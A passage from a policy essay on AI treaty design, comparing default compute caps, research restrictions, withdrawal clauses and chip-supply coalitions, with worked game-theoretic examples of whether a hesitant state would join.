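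Even at the slowest rate in the table, an unchanged cap becomes about twenty times looser in five years, so a rule that keeps the cap fixed does not work as a ratchet. The parties can slow the loosening by restricting research into better training methods, or offset it by lowering the cap.

### Lower caps and ordinary computers

The drawback of a falling cap is that it eventually covers consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that inspectors could monitor these at all and think it would be wrong to try.

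Going by the table, a cap of 10^24 FLOP that fell threefold a year would take a little over four years to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the MIRI draft requires no monitoring. If it fell sixfold a year, it would take about two and a half years. After that, inspectors could not enforce the cap without monitoring small clusters too.

The cap would affect household machines later. A high-end gaming graphics card performs at most about 10^14 operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed in training, it would need more than three years to complete 4 × 10^21 FLOP, but only about five weeks to complete 1.3 × 10^20. Limited memory would make actual training slower and harder. Still, at the faster rate, enforcing the cap after five years could mean policing gaming computers.

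This is a good reason not to rely on a falling cap for decades, but a much weaker reason not to lower it in its first years. The cap also need not fall at once. Suppose the parties judge that models are safe if they are no more capable than those a 10^25 run produces today. A cap of 10^24 starts with a tenfold margin, which lasts about two years if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and 15 months if it falls sixfold. The parties could leave the cap alone until the margin ran out, but they would first have to agree on the safe level.

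The MIRI draft would address the cause of the loosening by restricting research that greatly reduces the computation needed for general-purpose AI, as well as work on training spread over many sites and on more efficient AI chips. Larger legal training runs could use only approved techniques. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor.

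Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and the precedents are mixed. The United States has treated nuclear weapons information as secret by default since 1946, and building a bomb also requires scarce uranium or plutonium. It also controlled exports of encryption software as a weapon until 1996, but PGP, a free encryption program, spread around the world in 1991. A training method is closer to PGP, because one person can publish it and anyone can copy it. The number of researchers would also matter less if AI systems could do the research. Scher and colleagues warn that governments would then have to control how people use existing models, which would require more intrusive checks.

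A research ban can be useful even if it leaks. If it slowed the yearly reduction in the computation needed for training from threefold to about 1.7-fold, a run at a fixed cap of 10^24 would, after five years, match a run of about 1.6 × 10^25 using today's methods, instead of 2.4 × 10^26. A cap lowered each year to offset the reduction would take more than eight years to reach 10^22, twice as long as without the ban. The restrictions would limit the freedom of thousands of researchers. The alternative is to let the cap weaken each year or to extend inspections to ever smaller computers, and those inspections would affect far more people.

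## Which default protects safety without keeping states out

A compute cap that no single government can loosen does little good if it leads the governments with the strongest AI industries to refuse to sign. A good default therefore has to keep risk low if the conditions for the next phase are never met, be one that states expecting deadlock would still accept, and hold once states can leave.

| Default | Risk if the trigger never fires | Would a state that expects deadlock join? | Does it hold once a state can leave? |
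|---|---|---|---|
| Talks go on | High, because companies can train models of any size | Yes, since it gives up almost nothing | Yes, but there is little to obey |
| Sunset clause on a cap | Low until the end date, then high | Probably, if the term is short | Fairly well, because waiting is often cheaper than leaving |
| Automatic escalation | Low, if governments enforce the stricter rules | Only if the penalty is mild or staying out is costly | Poorly, if the penalty is harsh |
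| Ratchet | Lowest, if the cap falls as training methods improve | Rarely | Until one state decides that the limits will never loosen |

None of the four defaults passes all three tests. Talks keep every state in but limit nothing. A ratchet can limit a lot, but Japan left the whaling convention after failing for three decades to loosen its moratorium on commercial whaling. Automatic penalties can take effect on time and then go unenforced, as happened after snapback restored the UN sanctions on Iran.

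### A hesitant state decides whether to join

Suppose a government is considering the invented roadmap but is not sure that it wants limits. It values the possible results as follows:

- The talks and the accident channel are worth 1 point, which it keeps whatever happens later.
- Negotiated limits are worth another 3 points. The government thinks the parties will agree on them with probability p.
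- If they don't agree, a strict default, such as a very low compute cap, costs it 5 points.
- Leaving the agreement costs 2 points in lost trade and goodwill.
- Staying out from the start is worth 0.

If L is what the government loses when negotiations fail, then joining is worth, on average,

1 + 3p − L(1 − p)

and the government should join if

p ≥ (L − 1) ÷ (L + 3)

Without a right to leave, L is 5, so the government joins only if it sees at least an even chance of a deal (4 ÷ 8 = 0.5). With a right to leave, it can lose at most 2, so it joins if p is at least 0.2. Governments that are more doubtful of a deal will therefore sign, but the strict cap will never restrain them, because they will accept the 2-point loss and leave if negotiations fail.

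If the government loses only 1.5 points under the default, obeying is better for it than leaving, so it stays under the cap. It joins if p is at least 0.11 (0.5 ÷ 4.5). The mild default therefore attracts more doubtful governments than the strict one does, and also keeps them.

A government that is certain of deadlock (p = 0) is harder to attract, because it joins only if it would lose no more from the default than the 1 point it gains from the talks. Drafters can make the default milder still or the first phase more valuable. If the talks came with useful benefits and were worth 2 points, even this government would accept a default that took away 1.5.

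These values will change after the government signs. If rivals outside the agreement pulled ahead and the burden of the mild cap grew by a tenth each year, the burden would pass 2 points in the fourth year and the government would leave. The burden could also shrink if better training methods let companies do more under the same cap.

### What a harsh default does to the bargaining

Once the government has joined, the default also affects which deals it will accept. Suppose a negotiated cap of 10^27 FLOP is worth 3 points to it, and each tenfold cut lowers that value by 2. If talks continue when nobody agrees, the government will accept a cap of 10^26, which is worth 1 point, and reject one of 10^25, which is worth −1. Under the strict default with no way out, it would accept any cap down to 10^23, which is worth −5, the same as refusing. Voters in Romer and Rosenthal's work approve larger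 school budgets for the same reason when the fallback budget is low.

If the government can leave, it will not accept anything worse than −2, so the lowest of these caps it would accept is 10^25. It would accept the same cap under the mild default. Making the penalty harsher than the cost of leaving adds no pressure.

Before signing, though, the government can foresee that others will use the default against it, so it should not expect a deal worth 3 points. The fourth column of the table assumes that bargaining ends halfway between 3 and the worst deal the government would accept.

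| Default | Worst deal it would accept | Chance of a deal it needs in order to join, if the deal is worth 3 | Chance it needs if the deal lands halfway | If negotiations fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks go on | 0 | None | None | It stays, without limits |
| Strict, no right to leave | −5 | 0.5 | 1 | It obeys, at a loss of 5 |
| Strict, with a right to leave | −2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | It leaves |
| Mild, with a right to leave | −1.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 | It obeys, at a loss of 1.5 |

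With no exit, a strict default now attracts only a government that is certain of a deal, and even that government neither gains nor loses by joining. In this example, the pressure that makes a strict default useful in negotiations also keeps the hesitant state out of them.

### Deep agreements and broad ones

Political scientists have a similar debate about treaties in general. In the early 1990s a group of scholars reported that states mostly comply with their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept this finding but argue that states comply because most treaties ask for only modest changes. They compare this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music.

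One definition of a treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In a model that uses this definition, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them equally, and if one cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a time. To sustain a 5 per cent cut, each country must threaten to abandon the treaty for two periods. Even a threat to abandon it forever can support a cut of no more than about 37 per cent, because the gain from cheating on a larger cut is too great for the threat to work.

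A strict cap that starts automatically is a deep agreement, and it takes effect just when the parties have failed to agree on something else, which is probably when their threats to punish cheating are least credible. If Downs and colleagues are right, drafters should not set a default deeper than the parties would be willing to enforce right after a breakdown.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett modeled treaties that have to enforce themselves and found that they can have many members only when cooperation gains little over acting alone. For example, suppose each of ten countries can restrain itself, and each one that does loses 2.5 points but gives 1 point to all ten, including itself. Three countries can sustain an agreement because each gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and if one left, the other two would lose by continuing. A fourth country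 gets 3 points by staying out and only 1.5 by joining, so only three join, although all ten would get 7.5 each if everyone did. If restraint took 9.5 points instead, all ten would join, but each would gain only 0.5.

Free-riding of this kind would also change the results in the example of the hesitant state. If the others slow down without it, staying out might be worth 1 point instead of 0. The state would then join only if p were at least 0.25, and if negotiations failed it would leave rather than obey even the mild cap, because leaving would lose it only 1 point overall.

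Trade agreements provide some evidence of a trade-off between depth and membership. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* uses a standard model that predicts trade between countries from features such as their size and distance. It finds that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization, were deepest when they had the fewest members. As more countries joined, the effect on trade shrank and eventually became statistically insignificant. But later members also differed from the founders in other ways, so the growth in membership alone may not explain the decline.

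Drafters may be able to get both depth and breadth by controlling the order in which states join. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, a 1998 article on admission standards and the order and speed of admission, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that large organisations that start small tend to become deeper than those that start with many members. The most reluctant states weaken the terms if everyone negotiates at once, but if a few willing states set demanding terms first, others can join when they are ready to accept them.

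A small agreement with deep commitments suits AI because few states have the chips to train the largest models. But a single outsider could build the system that the treaty bans, so such an agreement is safe only if its members can stop or outpace the states outside it.

### What rights to leave do to treaties

Most treaties let their members leave. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal clauses in 70 per cent of the agreements she sampled. Escape clauses, which suspend an obligation for a time without ending membership, appeared in only 19 per cent. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of the same book, she argues that states that fear uncertain outcomes usually keep some way to renegotiate, suspend or leave. A government would be right to find an AI treaty with no exit unusual.

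The length of notice matters as well as the right to withdraw. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental, and found that long notice periods are more likely where members would be tempted to cheat. A long notice period protects each member against others leaving suddenly.

In *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (2020), Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger used data on 619 environmental agreements, mostly for 2004 to 2014, to test whether the notice period for withdrawal affects signatures. They found that states were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, although few agreements had them. States were also more likely to sign if they had already signed other treaties with the same kind of withdrawal clause. Peacock and colleagues suggest that experts who advise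 on many treaties come to prefer familiar wording and like to confirm their earlier choices.

Both findings bear on the AI drafts. In an arms race every member is strongly tempted to defect, so the research supports the twelve months' notice of withdrawal in Scher and colleagues' draft over the four months in Finke's. But the Scher draft's requirement to disable chips before leaving would be unfamiliar, which could deter states from signing. A clause that helps with fisheries or freshwater might, however, matter much less in a negotiation over advanced AI, where governments would study every line.

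*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* models countries that can leave an agreement and are unsure about their own future policies. In the model, if a country might leave, members do better to cooperate less deeply at the start, and full cooperation is never best. But they should not make the agreement so shallow that nobody would ever leave, because they would give up too much to prevent a few exits. For an interim cap, this suggests accepting some chance that a state will leave.

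### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety policy, first published in 2023, set a strict default with a pledge to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

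Anthropic had much more to lose by following its policy than by rewriting it. No rule required its rivals to pause, so a pause would have let them overtake it, while rewriting the policy did only some damage to its reputation. The company could therefore be expected to change the rule before the rule did it serious harm.

The case is weaker evidence about treaties. A company can rewrite its own policy without asking anyone, while a state that leaves a treaty has to give notice and face the other parties. No rule restrained Anthropic's rivals, so we also cannot tell from the case whether the company would have kept a promise that they had made too. Finke notes that at the World Economic Forum a month earlier, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. This is consistent with the view that they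 might accept limits if their competitors did.

An AI treaty can state the same condition explicitly. A strict default could apply only while both the United States and China are parties, so neither would have to choose between breaking the treaty and falling behind the other.

### A coalition that controls the chips

Supporters of strict limits can reply that the hesitant state matters less than it seems. In a post about countries that refuse to join its treaty, MIRI argues that a coalition can succeed without every country if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The supply chain depends on a few companies. Mostly American companies design the chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of them in a few plants, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Two Korean companies and an American one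 dominate production of the special memory the chips need. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, MIRI thinks outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out.

MIRI proposes rewarding members with access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Outsiders would get no advanced chips, and members would ban imports of their AI services. Members would also forbid their own citizens to help with banned research anywhere, because a few researchers who moved abroad could take dangerous expertise with them.

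If the coalition can impose a 3-point penalty on states outside it, the hesitant state joins even under the strict default when p is at least 0.125. Leaving would then lose it 5 points (the original 2 plus the penalty), the same as obeying the strict default. With any larger penalty, the state would do better to stay and obey.

Pressure on outsiders makes a strict default easier to sign and harder to leave. Scholefield and colleagues reach a similar but milder conclusion. They think trade and a share in AI's benefits are the most promising of the incentives they review, and they describe a proposal by Trager and colleagues under which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

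However, no coalition can pressure the United States or China into accepting a strict default. MIRI's argument assumes that both have already joined, so it does not cover the case in which one of them hesitates. Drafters could offer both countries terms they will accept and pressure other states to accept the strict default, but those states would notice the unequal treatment.

MIRI's argument also weakens with time. MIRI concedes that outsiders' research could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, though it thinks this would take a country with few chips many years. If the computation needed for a given result fell threefold each year, about 1,300 Nvidia H100s could do after five years what 320,000 can do now. If it fell sixfold each year, about 40 would be enough. A poor outsider would not improve its methods that fast by itself, but it might copy methods from abroad. MIRI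 accepts that some risk remains without worldwide coverage.

### A modest cap that renews itself

Drafters can also combine the defaults, taking a deadline from automatic escalation, renewal by silence from the Arctic fisheries agreement and the kind of exit that most treaties have. For the invented roadmap, such a combination might work like this:

1. If the five states have not adopted a verification protocol by 1 January 2030, a cap of 10^28 FLOP takes effect. It is ten times looser than the planned cap.
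2. The cap renews every two years unless at least two states object.
3. Any state can leave on twelve months' notice. The others stay under the cap unless two of them ask to suspend it.

The drafters should write the cap into the treaty as a specific number at signing. If the cap were "the largest training run so far", companies would race to complete a larger one before the deadline.

Suppose 10^28 FLOP is about the size of the largest runs in 2030, that companies would otherwise make them four times larger each year, and that better methods cut the computation needed threefold each year. Without a cap, the effective size of the largest run would grow twelvefold a year, or about 250,000-fold in five years. With the cap, only the methods would improve, and effective size would grow 243-fold. Companies would take five years to make the progress that would otherwise take a little over two.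 The cap would slow progress without halting it, but it would do so even if negotiations failed, while endless talks would not slow progress at all.

A looser cap is also easier to check. A run of 10^28 FLOP in 90 days would need more than three million H100s and about 4.5 gigawatts of power. Other states would find such a site hard to miss, even if newer chips reduced both figures.

The two-objection rule prevents one government from ending the cap for everyone, and a government that no longer wants the cap can leave instead. A year's notice gives the others time to react. According to Finke, the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes twelve months, so a state that had obeyed the cap could probably not finish a very large new site before its notice expired. It could start building before giving notice, so the parties' reports should cover construction.

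The biggest weakness of this design is that a leading state could prefer the interim cap to the planned cap with its inspections. The interim cap might then stay in place for decades, as the test-ban treaty's preparatory arrangements have. Lowering the cap in steps would put pressure on such a state but would also increase the burden of complying, and once that burden passed 2 points in the example, the state would leave. Drafters could instead start by giving members more to lose by leaving, such as access to shared data centres, and lower the cap only after that.

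### The best case against a combined default

Supporters of a plain sunset clause can argue that governments know least about AI at the start, so a strict cap for five years is better than a loose one for twenty. The strict cap would apply while alignment research is weakest, and a government that dislikes it would only have to wait for it to expire. This is a good argument if researchers can use the five years well. If they can't, the cap will end with alignment unsolved and companies well supplied with chips. A compromise would be to replace the strict cap with the loose one after five years, instead of leaving no cap.

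Diplomats could object that any written default discourages states from signing, because it forces governments to argue about failure before they trust one another and lets opponents at home campaign against the worst clause in the text. In the example, a government that puts the chance of a deal below 0.11 refuses the mild default but would have joined open-ended talks. Those talks might have raised its estimate, as years of joint work on earthquake data helped the test ban. If a roadmap's first phase is mainly meant to build contacts, it might be better to leave the written default out of it, so that a state can join the talks without accepting the cap.

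But a roadmap that leaves out a default still has one, and a government's lawyers will notice. The evidence that written defaults deter states is also thin, because samples of concluded treaties leave out those that such a clause prevented. The objection is probably right about harsh defaults that states cannot escape, but it is much less convincing about a default that burdens a state less than leaving would.

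Supporters of a strict halt would make the opposite complaint, that the modest cap sacrifices safety to get signatures. Suppose models become uncontrollable when the effective size of the largest training run is a hundred times what it was in 2030. Companies would get there in under two years without a cap and in a little over four with the modest one. Two extra years may not be enough to solve alignment, and a government that signed might relax too early. If the danger is that close, a halt that the United States and China agreed to enforce against everyone else would be worth much more than a mild rule with many members. But both countries would have to accept the halt, and each would want to know what happened to it if the other left.
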